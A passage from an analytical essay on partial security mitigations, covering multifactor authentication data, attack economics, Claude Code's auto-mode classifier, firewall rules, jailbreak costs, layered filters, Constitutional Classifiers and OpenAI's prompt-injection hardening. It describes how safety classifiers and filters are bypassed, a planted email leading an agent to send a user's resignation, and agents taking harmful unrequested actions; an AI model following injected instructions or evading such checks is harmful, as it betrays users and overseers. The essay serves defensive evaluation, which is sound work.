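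Extra checks also lock out legitimate users. In one experiment, 38% of the users Google challenged didn't have their phone with them, and 34% couldn't remember their secondary email address. Google gave this as its reason for not requiring extra checks at every sign-in.

Microsoft has studied business accounts, which are usually more valuable to attackers. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) compares accounts that needed only a password with accounts that could also demand a second proof, usually a code on the user's phone. Specialists examined the logs of a sample of suspicious sessions over five months in 2022 and confirmed 15,195 compromised accounts without the second proof and 1,525 with it. The researchers estimated what share of all compromises these represented and scaled the numbers up. By this estimate, attackers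 had compromised 1.0071% of the accounts without the second proof and 0.0079% of those with it, a reduction of 99.22%.

That figure is less certain than its two decimal places imply. The two groups of accounts were of similar size, so the confirmed cases alone suggest only about a tenfold difference. The rest comes from an estimate that the specialists had found roughly 2.6% of the compromises on better-protected accounts but only about 0.2% of those on the other accounts. Organisations that require a second proof of identity may also be more careful in other ways.

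Another part of the study avoids most of these problems. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with a second proof where attackers had obtained the correct password and tried to use it. The second proof protected 98.6% of these accounts, and without it most of the attackers would presumably have got in. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, compared with about 1% for Microsoft's own app. Meyer and colleagues recommend switching on the second proof by default.

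### Why most people escape attack

In Microsoft's figures, about 99% of the accounts protected only by a password were also not compromised during the five months. If attackers search every system for its weakest point, as premise 2 of Willison's argument suggests, far more of those accounts should have been compromised.

Florêncio and Herley (2013) try to explain this gap in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* They argue that someone who attacks many people has to make a profit on average, so an attack that looks easy against one person can lose money when tried on everyone. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

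Herley (2014) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that if users had to block every possible attack to be safe, nearly every security measure would have no benefit until they had installed all of them. Two billion internet users can't all face that requirement, because there aren't enough attackers to pursue each one persistently. Even with two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one.

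A criminal who wants money has to satisfy

average gain per attack > cost per attack,

where the average includes the attacks that fail. Some attacks, such as spam, cost little more to send to two million people than to one million. Attacks that need work on each victim are different, because the criminal has to choose victims who will repay the effort. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The criminal then has to find some visible sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* puts the result simply: "most users never experience most attacks".

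Thieves who get into an account must also get the money out. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to receive the money and forward it by a method banks can't reverse. Herley cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

A mitigation with gaps can therefore prevent a lot of crime by making attacks unprofitable, and criminals may never look for the gaps. But Herley accepts that defending against every attack is the right aim for high-assurance systems. If the prize were infinitely valuable or attacks cost nothing, his profit condition would rule nobody out. It also doesn't apply to spies or others who aren't after money.

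Cheap language models may weaken the argument too. Herley treats researching a victim and writing a convincing message as costing roughly as much for the thousandth victim as for the first, but a model can now do much of that work. Prompt injections are also easy to copy. One that works against a popular assistant might reach thousands of people for little more than the cost of the emails, though the attacker would still have to turn the access into money.

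### Claude Code's auto mode

The coding agent Claude Code runs commands on its user's computer, and by default used to ask the user to approve them. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

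The classifier misses some dangerous actions, but so did the people it replaced. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That alone proves little, since most requests are probably harmless. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Anthropic's figures imply these results:

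| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers' catch rate averaged 13.6%, but it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed at 89%. Using both would have caught very little more than auto mode alone, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

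Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model judged the harm.

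Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier, and Apollo held others back for a second test. The share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% across both sets. Among the attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

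Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run the prompt injection test in which all 720 attempts failed. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate treats every run as an independent trial, but ten runs of one scenario largely repeat the same attack. If the 72 scenarios are the only independent trials, the limit is about 4%. The attackers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they hadn't adapted them to the models in the test.

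The test is also poor evidence that auto mode did much to stop injections. With permission checks switched off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, a model without auto mode would have about an even chance of resisting 720 independent attempts. The benefit of such a check is clearer in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time when its coding tool had full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review, which OpenAI has since updated. The review therefore prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

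Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as Anthropic's, preferred auto mode to constant human approval but noted that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worried more about prompt injection than about accidents, and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop an attack hidden in a software package whose setup instructions looked normal. Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a researcher described a working attack within three weeks.

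Anthropic's evidence strongly supports the claim that auto mode is better than what it replaced. Whether it is safe to rely on depends on what the agent could damage. If an agent attempted one dangerous command a month, about ten a year would get past a human reviewer and about 1.3 past auto mode, at the rates in Anthropic's experiment. The chance of at least one getting past auto mode during the year would still be about 75%, which is unacceptable if a single command could destroy a company's only copy of its customer records.

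Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People caught little in the test, but they may pay more attention to a few important decisions than to a long series of minor ones, since the same users who approve 97% of individual requests reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, for instance by running them in a sandbox.

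### When a safer tool gets a more dangerous job

A mitigation can work exactly as advertised and still leave its owner no safer, because people may take more risks once they have it. The expected loss from an assistant is roughly

number of hostile inputs × share that succeed × damage per success.

Suppose an assistant receives 100 hostile messages a year and 10% of them succeed, so attackers succeed ten times. A mitigation cuts the success rate a hundredfold, to 0.1%. Reassured, the owner opens the assistant to the public, and it now receives 10,000 hostile messages a year, so attackers still succeed ten times. If the owner has also connected it to the payroll system, each success may do more damage, which would make the total loss higher than before.

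The owner may still have made a sensible decision, since an assistant that serves the public does more useful work. But the owner may credit the mitigation with a hundredfold improvement and overlook that exposure has also grown a hundredfold.

A much smaller increase in exposure would cancel out auto mode's advantage. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers missed 910, nearly eight times as many. If people responded to auto mode by giving their agents eight times as many opportunities to do harm, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before.

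People can also become careless when security has not improved, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. An organisation relaxes a safety rule, suffers no disaster, and gradually starts to treat the relaxed rule as normal. Commentators have partly blamed this process for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Schneier (2016), in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, applied the idea to computer security and recommended watching for weak signals of trouble.

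In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger uses the term for a gradual and systemic over-reliance on the output of language models. He argues, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that companies let untrusted output trigger consequential actions and skip human oversight because "it worked last time". This is a particular danger with a 99% mitigation, because its owner goes long periods without a visible failure.

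There is good evidence that users of coding agents become less careful. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Some of these users may have found the requests annoying, so the figures don't prove that an absence of attacks had made them confident. The figures do affect how auto mode compares with what it replaced, since many people had no check before it.

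The evidence that auto mode itself increases exposure is weaker. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, and that it lets agents work alone for longer. One customer, Nuro, leaves research agents running overnight. A 25% rise in output is far too small to cancel an eightfold improvement, but the number of pull requests doesn't measure how much private data an agent can reach or how much hostile text it reads. Early adopters may also have been increasing their output anyway. A better test would be to assign auto mode to some teams at random and compare the total damage over several months.

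Some Anthropic staff have spoken with more confidence than the results justify. Willison quotes one who said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and another who joked that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison had predicted that coding agents would have a Challenger disaster in 2026, and in August he wrote that he would dearly like to be wrong.

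### Firewall rules while websites waited for an update

A partial mitigation can also be valuable when people need it for only a few days. On 3 December 2025, the developers of React, a popular library for building websites, disclosed a flaw that let a stranger run programs on a website's server by sending it one specially written request. They released a corrected version the same day (React, 2025), but website owners still had to install it. The developers had warned hosting companies in advance so that those companies could add temporary protection.

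Much of this protection consisted of firewall rules that looked for the attack in incoming requests. The hosting company Vercel says in *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* that its firewall blocked more than six million attempts in the following weeks. Vercel also offered $50,000 for each new way past the firewall, and the 116 researchers who took part found 20 techniques. It updated its rules 20 times in the first 48 hours of the programme and shared what it had learned with other hosting companies.

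When Vercel paid skilled researchers to look for gaps, they found 20, most within days, which strongly supports premise 2. But Vercel paid about $1 million to learn about the gaps and close them, and its customers meanwhile had time to update. Hosting companies similarly gave websites time to update after WordPress disclosed its own flaw the following year.

The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of how much damage the firewalls prevented. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* counts 582 million matches with its rules in about nine days. Several of the most common labels on the requests belonged to security scanners, so some senders were probably looking for vulnerable websites so they could warn the owners. Cloudflare also had to add a rule for requests designed to get past its original one.

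Vercel could measure its firewall's performance better because it added a second mitigation inside its customers' applications, which blocked the step that the attack needed to run code. Whenever this mitigation stopped an attack, Vercel knew that the attack had got past the firewall. On that basis it calls the firewall "highly effective" in practice, although it doesn't publish how many attacks got through.

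Emergency mitigations can also cause harm. Cloudflare began changing its firewall so that it could inspect larger requests for the React attack. One of its internal testing tools couldn't handle the new size, so engineers switched the tool off, which triggered an old programming error. Websites responsible for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for around 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). This was a damaging mistake, but a short outage is usually much less serious than letting strangers run programs on a company's servers.

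Cloudflare and AWS (2025) both issued firewall rules but still told customers to update immediately. React's developers warned website owners not to depend on hosting companies' protection, and Vercel wrote that such measures "only buy time". A customer who put off the update and relied on Vercel's firewall would have stayed safe only if Vercel learned of every new bypass before an attacker used it.

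## Raising the cost of attack and adding layers

Vercel's firewall made the React attack harder but not impossible. Security engineers often defend such measures by saying that they "raise the bar", meaning that the extra effort will put some attackers off. They also say that an organisation can combine several partial mitigations, so that an attack which beats one will probably fail against another. These arguments depend on how much work a measure adds and how often the same attack beats several layers, but the people who make them seldom give figures for either.

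### What a claim about cost should contain

Thomas Dullien, a security researcher who worked at Google's Project Zero and publishes as halvarflake, complained in 2020 that people propose mitigations with "very handwavy and non-scientific justifications", such as that they raise the bar. Outsiders then can't tell what the designers expected or what they gave up for it. Dullien thinks of most mitigations as a tax, because somebody has to put up with slower software, more complicated code or things that stop working. Before anyone ships one, he wants three things:

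1. A design document with a precise claim. Ideally, the claim is that nobody can reliably exploit bugs like certain named ones from the past. Designers who can only claim that attacks become harder should say by how much, for instance that an attack on such a bug will take more than a given number of months to develop.
2. A test by somebody experienced in writing attacks, who spends four to eight weeks of full-time work trying to get past the mitigation with those old bugs.
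3. A strict review of the code, especially if it runs in the kernel, the core of an operating system.

Dullien expects most mitigations to fail the test. He considers this good news, because the designers have avoided burdening everybody for little or no benefit.

He is right to demand a number. The 16-bit version of memory randomisation did make attacks harder, but if its designers had been required to state in a design document that attackers could beat it in less than four minutes on average, fewer people might have relied on it.

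The test suits the mitigations Dullien has in mind, which protect programs from expert attackers. It would be too strict for mitigations aimed at unskilled attackers. An expert with several weeks could get past a login code sent by text message, but in Google's study these codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing.

### A protection that brought its own vulnerability

A mitigation also adds code, and attackers can exploit faults in that code. Samsung adds its own security features to the Android kernel on its phones. In the Galaxy A50's kernel, Jann Horn (2020) of Project Zero found a memory error in one of these features, the Process Authenticator, which tracks the identities of certain running programs. With careful timing, an attacker could make it release the same piece of memory twice. Horn used this to build an attack, though he called it very unreliable.

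Horn also doubted that some of Samsung's other additions did much good. One stopped attackers from changing the kernel's record of each program's privileges. But an attacker with enough control over the kernel to change those records could read or alter the user's data directly. Horn thought the feature only blocked simple, ready-made tools that nobody had adapted for Samsung phones. He concluded that such changes weren't worth making, because they give attackers more code to attack and make it harder for Samsung to adopt new versions of the Linux kernel.

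Horn's own attack shows why slow updates matter. It used a second flaw, which he had reported in September 2018 and Linux developers had quickly fixed. The A50 still lacked the fix after its November 2019 security update. Horn doesn't prove that Samsung's additions caused this delay.

Samsung's protections do seem to make attacks harder now. Pazukhin (2026), in *From graphics driver to root shell*, considers an attacker who can read and write any part of a phone's memory. On an ordinary Linux kernel, that attacker could take over by changing a single number. On a Galaxy phone, the simple methods make the phone crash and restart. However, Pazukhin's company, Jamf, has analysed bypasses of these protections that it observed in real use. To judge whether the protections were worth having, a buyer would need to know how many days or months of work those bypasses took.

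### Chrome's XSS Auditor

Google removed Chrome's XSS Auditor, a partial mitigation, after judging it not worth keeping. The feature, which Acunetix's *XSS Auditor* dates to 2010, targeted one kind of cross-site scripting (XSS). In this kind, an attacker puts code in a link, and a vulnerable website copies it into the page that the victim sees. The victim's browser then runs the code. XSS Auditor compared each request with the page that came back. If the same code appeared in both, Chrome removed it or blocked the page. According to The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*, the feature wasn't designed to stop attacks in which the website had stored the hostile code earlier.

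PortSwigger's *The age of browser XSS filters is over* reports that people found so many ways past the Auditor that Chrome's developers treated a bypass as an ordinary bug, not a security problem. Sophos quotes Eduardo Vela Nava, a Google security engineer, as saying that his team examined every internal XSS bug that triggered the Auditor over three months and found bypasses for all of them. The team had no evidence that the Auditor stopped any XSS.

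This doesn't prove that the Auditor was useless. Google's engineers know far more about browsers than most attackers do, and some attackers may have given up when Chrome blocked their first attempt. If bypasses had been the only problem, Google could have kept the Auditor for the attacks it did stop, since it usually took almost no computing time.

But the Auditor also did harm. It broke some legitimate websites when a page contained code that was also in the request. Vela Nava said it was hard to explain to developers why they should fix a bug when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack. Worse, the Auditor gave attackers a new way to spy on people. An attacker could put a piece of code in a link to a victim's private page, and if the Auditor reacted, the attacker knew that the page contained that code.

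Chrome's developers tried blocking whole pages, then went back to removing only the suspicious code, but couldn't get rid of these leaks. Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, announced that Google would drop the feature, listing "Bypasses abound" as his first reason. Google disabled it that August. Medley, in *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 78*, gives the leaks and the widely known bypasses as the reasons for removing it altogether.

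Microsoft had already removed a similar filter from its Edge browser in 2018. WebKit's developers, who make the software behind Apple's Safari, kept theirs until 2021. Fulgham (2021) wrote in *Intent to Remove* that the work of maintaining it far outweighed its "small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit". By then websites had a better option, Content Security Policy, which lets a site specify which scripts the browser may run.

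None of these developers argued that a filter must be perfect. They compared a doubtful benefit with known harms and available alternatives.

### When expert work becomes cheap

In *More Bang for Your Bug!*, Vela Nava and Meyer (2024) drew on Google's Kernel CTF, a contest in which people try to exploit the Linux kernel. They concluded that some mitigations have very high overhead, that others don't adequately address whole classes of vulnerability, and that users struggle to tell which ones are worth enabling. They proposed judging each mitigation by data on its effects on security, speed and the amount of code open to attack. A contest is a good source of such data because a mitigation that entrants keep beating evidently adds little to their work. But the results only apply to attackers with similar skills and tools, and those have changed a great deal since 2024.

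Anthropic's April 2026 report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes testing the model on flaws that the company's earlier Opus 4.6 model had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. In some cases Mythos Preview took hours to write an attack that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. One attack that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux computer cost under $1,000 and took half a day, but it depended on a permission that most well-secured machines don't grant.

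Carlini and colleagues distinguish mitigations that make an attack impossible without some further flaw from those that only make it tedious. Because a model can work through tedious steps quickly, they expect measures that rely mainly on "friction rather than hard barriers may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries".

They count the randomisation of the kernel's position in memory as a hard barrier, for example. Mythos Preview got past it several times by finding another flaw that revealed the position. So a hard barrier, in their sense, is one that an attacker needs a separate vulnerability to overcome, and a model can search for that vulnerability too.

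Suppose a mitigation adds three months of expert work to an attack, and the work costs $60,000. It will deter criminals who expect to make less than that. If a model can do the work for $1,000, the same mitigation will deter only those who expect to make less than $1,000. The defender would have to make the work 60 times longer to restore the original cost, which may be impossible. If the defence instead relied on a secret random number, and guessing it became 60 times cheaper, the defender could easily make up for that by adding six bits, which would multiply the number of possible values by 64.

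Dullien's suggested claim, that an attack takes more than a certain number of months, therefore needs a date and a description of the attacker's tools.

A recent test by a British government body suggests how cheap break-ins might become. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had no deliberate way in and whose design had passed a security review. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's model broke in on all 12 attempts, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. The fastest attempt used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

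The $50 figure doesn't establish what breaking into a real company would cost, because the network had no security staff watching it, a setup mistake gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse. But Herley argued that most people escape attack because attacking them isn't profitable, and this protects fewer people and companies as each attack gets cheaper.

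Carlini and colleagues expect readily available expertise to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers can use models to find and fix bugs before releasing their software. That would favour defences that remove flaws over those that make flaws more laborious to exploit.

### The price of breaking an AI model's safeguards

The best hacking models come with safeguards, so the difficulty of hacking now depends partly on the difficulty of jailbreaking them. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute had its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests, in two systems released six months apart. Both tests concerned the misuse of biology. The experts broke the older system in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

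This is roughly the kind of figure Dullien asked for. The safeguards made a jailbreak about 40 times more work for an expert, and the institute thinks a novice would need far longer. It also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so all of them would fail Willison's standard.

Protection can be uneven within a single model, which an average would hide. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that one model took about five hours to break for requests about biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. Such figures can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

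FAR.AI, a research group, measures the attacker's cost in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI tried to get reliable help with chemical, biological or computer attacks from four leading models. It failed with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

Somebody who wants help with a weapon can use whichever model is easiest to break. If four models are equally useful and one costs $300 to jailbreak, the attacker pays $300 even if the others would cost a million. A company that improves its safeguards may therefore do little to raise the attacker's cost until its competitors do the same. Prompt injection is different, because the attacker has to beat the assistant the victim uses. A company that makes its assistant harder to attack protects its customers whatever its competitors do.

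The AI Security Institute argues that safeguards are useful even if they only delay misuse. Developing a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so people will eventually have that ability without any safeguards. Strong protection on the most capable systems can leave an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about the danger but few attackers can exploit it. The React firewall rules were worth deploying for a similar reason, but website owners knew exactly which update to install in the meantime, while a government preparing for the misuse of biology has a much less definite task.

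### How much a second layer adds

Suppose an email assistant has two filters. One checks incoming messages and the other checks the actions that the assistant is about to take. Each stops 99% of a tester's attacks when used alone, and an attack has to beat both to do harm. The share that gets through is

share that beats the message filter × share of those that also beats the action filter.

If the filters' mistakes are independent, the share of attacks that get past both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But if half of the attacks that get past the message filter also get past the action filter, the share is 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. The action filter then only halves the number of successful attacks, even though it stops 99% of attacks on its own.

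| Attacks past the message filter that also beat the action filter | Attacks that beat both |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

The most important figure is how often attacks that beat one filter also beat the other. Multiplying the two failure rates assumes a value for this figure, but a tester can measure it by collecting the attacks that beat one filter and trying them on the other.

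Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers can be used to check whether people and a classifier make independent mistakes. The testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked, but only 5% of those it would have allowed, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. If the mistakes had been independent, about 9.5% of the commands would have got past both, compared with the actual 10.4%. The difference is small only because the testers caught so few of the commands.

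Two filters are especially likely to make the same mistakes if they use similar models trained on similar examples. Layers of conventional software can also fail together. The AI model Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let a stranger take over a server. Operating systems often protect against this type of flaw by placing in memory a secret value that an overflow would damage, and by randomising the kernel's position. FreeBSD used a version of the secret value that covered only functions handling text, and the flawed function stored its data as numbers. FreeBSD also didn't randomise the kernel's position. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have dismissed the flaw as harmless if they had only read the code. They discovered the missing protections because the model tried the attack.

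The Linux kernel did better. Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it hadn't turned any into a working attack, which Carlini and colleagues credit to the kernel's layers of defence. When the model started from an ordinary user's account, it succeeded nearly a dozen times by combining two, three or four vulnerabilities. The layers work well partly because an attacker needs different kinds of flaws to get past them. For example, a flaw that lets an attacker change memory doesn't usually reveal where the important data is, so the attacker needs another flaw to find it.

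An attack is much easier when the attacker can tell which layer stopped each attempt. Suppose an attack has two separate parts, one to beat each of two filters, and each part takes about 100 tries to get right. If the assistant's response shows which filter blocked the attempt, the attacker can perfect one part at a time, in about 200 tries total, rather than the roughly 10,000 needed to get both parts right at once when the response shows only that the attack failed.

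Each layer also adds false alarms. If the two filters each independently block 1% of legitimate tasks, the assistant will fail at almost 2% of them.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented layers around an AI model are probably Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples it generates from written rules about what is allowed. In the original system, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer as it was written. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) compares this arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places.

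In one test, 405 people were invited to break a model protected by a prototype classifier, with up to $15,000 offered for a universal jailbreak. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The prototype also refused a great many harmless requests, so this result doesn't show what a usable version could achieve. One participant did appear to succeed, but only because an error in the surrounding software let text through for a short time after the classifier had flagged it.

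A later version was practical enough for real use. In an automated test, the model alone refused 14% of jailbreak attempts, and the model with classifiers refused more than 95%, so the classifiers stopped at least 81 of every 86 attempts that the model would have let through. The classifiers increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computation by about 24%. The attackers in this test couldn't adapt to the classifiers, and the refusal rate would probably be lower against attackers who could.

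Anthropic has since redesigned the system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions by letting people attack them. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts |
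|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Check on the model's internal activity, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The numbers of jailbreaks are too small to support precise comparisons. If the newest version were no better than the oldest, the expected number of high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts would be 3.7, but there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Experts outside the prize programme also did better than its participants, using automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a larger classifier.

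The two newest versions don't use layers the way the arithmetic above assumes. In the newest, a check that takes very little computing examines every conversation and passes the most suspicious, about 5.5% of them, to a classifier. An attack that escapes the first check never reaches the classifier, so the attacker has to fool only one of them. If two independent 99% filters worked like this, almost 2% of attacks would get through, about twice as many as with one filter. Anthropic reduces this problem by making the first check flag far more conversations than it would be acceptable to block. The benefit is that the newest version needs about one-fortieth of the computing that the single classifier did. It also refuses only 0.05% of requests in ordinary use.

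For conversations that reach the classifier, the system combines its score with that of the lightweight check. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 recorded attacks. The lightweight check's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the lightweight check with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. They chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data they used for the test, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should. The results are still good evidence that a layer adds more if it works differently from the others.

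A successful jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks similar to those that had beaten the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A would-be weapon-maker who couldn't check the answers would be relying on less accurate information.

Partial mitigations are also well suited to weapons misuse because an attacker needs more than one success. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need detailed, correct answers to most of a long series of questions. By contrast, a thief who hides a prompt injection in an email may need the assistant to follow it only once.

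### Victorian iron

In September 2025 The Economist compared AI systems to the great structures of Victorian England. Victorian engineers couldn't trust their iron, which was often poor, so they made everything stronger than it needed to be. The magazine said AI engineers, by contrast, are used to fixing errors one at a time and often act as if more training data and better instructions would solve the problem.

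Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, mostly agreed that developers building on language models need to think about tolerances and redundancy. But he didn't think this approach suited security, because an attacker will find whatever gets through.

Suppose one iron bar in 100 is faulty, and a bridge builder uses two bars at every joint, either of which could carry the load alone. If the faults are independent, one joint in 10,000 has two faulty bars. Ordinary traffic is no more likely to strain that joint than any other, so the bridge will probably stand for a long time. But a saboteur who could test the joints would look for the faulty one and put all the weight there.

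The same is true of two independent 99% filters. Their combined failure rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to attacks from the tester's sample. Even an attacker who learned nothing from failure would have a 50% chance of success after about 6,900 independent attempts.

Willison's objection is decisive against a company that stacks similar filters and calls the result safe. It is weaker against The Economist's broader advice to expect bad material, which resembles David C's advice to developers. A fixed rule can also be a very good second layer. If it stops an assistant from sending anything outside the company, it blocks every attack that gets past an AI filter, at least when the attacker wants data sent to an outsider. Willison's own remedy, removing one part of the lethal trifecta, is such a rule.

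### OpenAI's rapid response

OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, but it thinks it can reduce the harm by finding attacks before criminals do. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this for its browser agent. OpenAI trained a model to invent injections and used them to train the agent, as it later did with GPT-Red. The attacking model could read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. When the model found a new type of attack, OpenAI also looked for ways to improve the other safeguards.

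In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI used this attack to strengthen the agent, and by December 2025 it had given all Atlas users a newly trained version. It also plans to copy the methods of real attackers it observes and use them in the same process.

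A fast response can reduce losses even if it doesn't reduce the number of weaknesses. Suppose criminals discover ten new kinds of injection a year, one after another, and each works until OpenAI blocks it. If that takes 30 days, users are exposed for 300 days a year. If it takes two days, they are exposed for 20. But a vendor can only respond to an attack it has noticed, and a quiet theft from a few mailboxes may go unnoticed for months.

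OpenAI says the process is showing early promise and can make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". Dullien objected to claims like this, because the announcement includes no figures for how much more attacks cost or how far losses have fallen. OpenAI's later tests of GPT-5.6 are better evidence that such training works, but they didn't measure losses among users.

OpenAI's advice to customers is more cautious than its hopes for the process. The company recommends that they keep the agent logged out of their accounts whenever a task allows it, check what it is about to send or buy, and avoid broad requests, such as to read their email and do whatever is needed.
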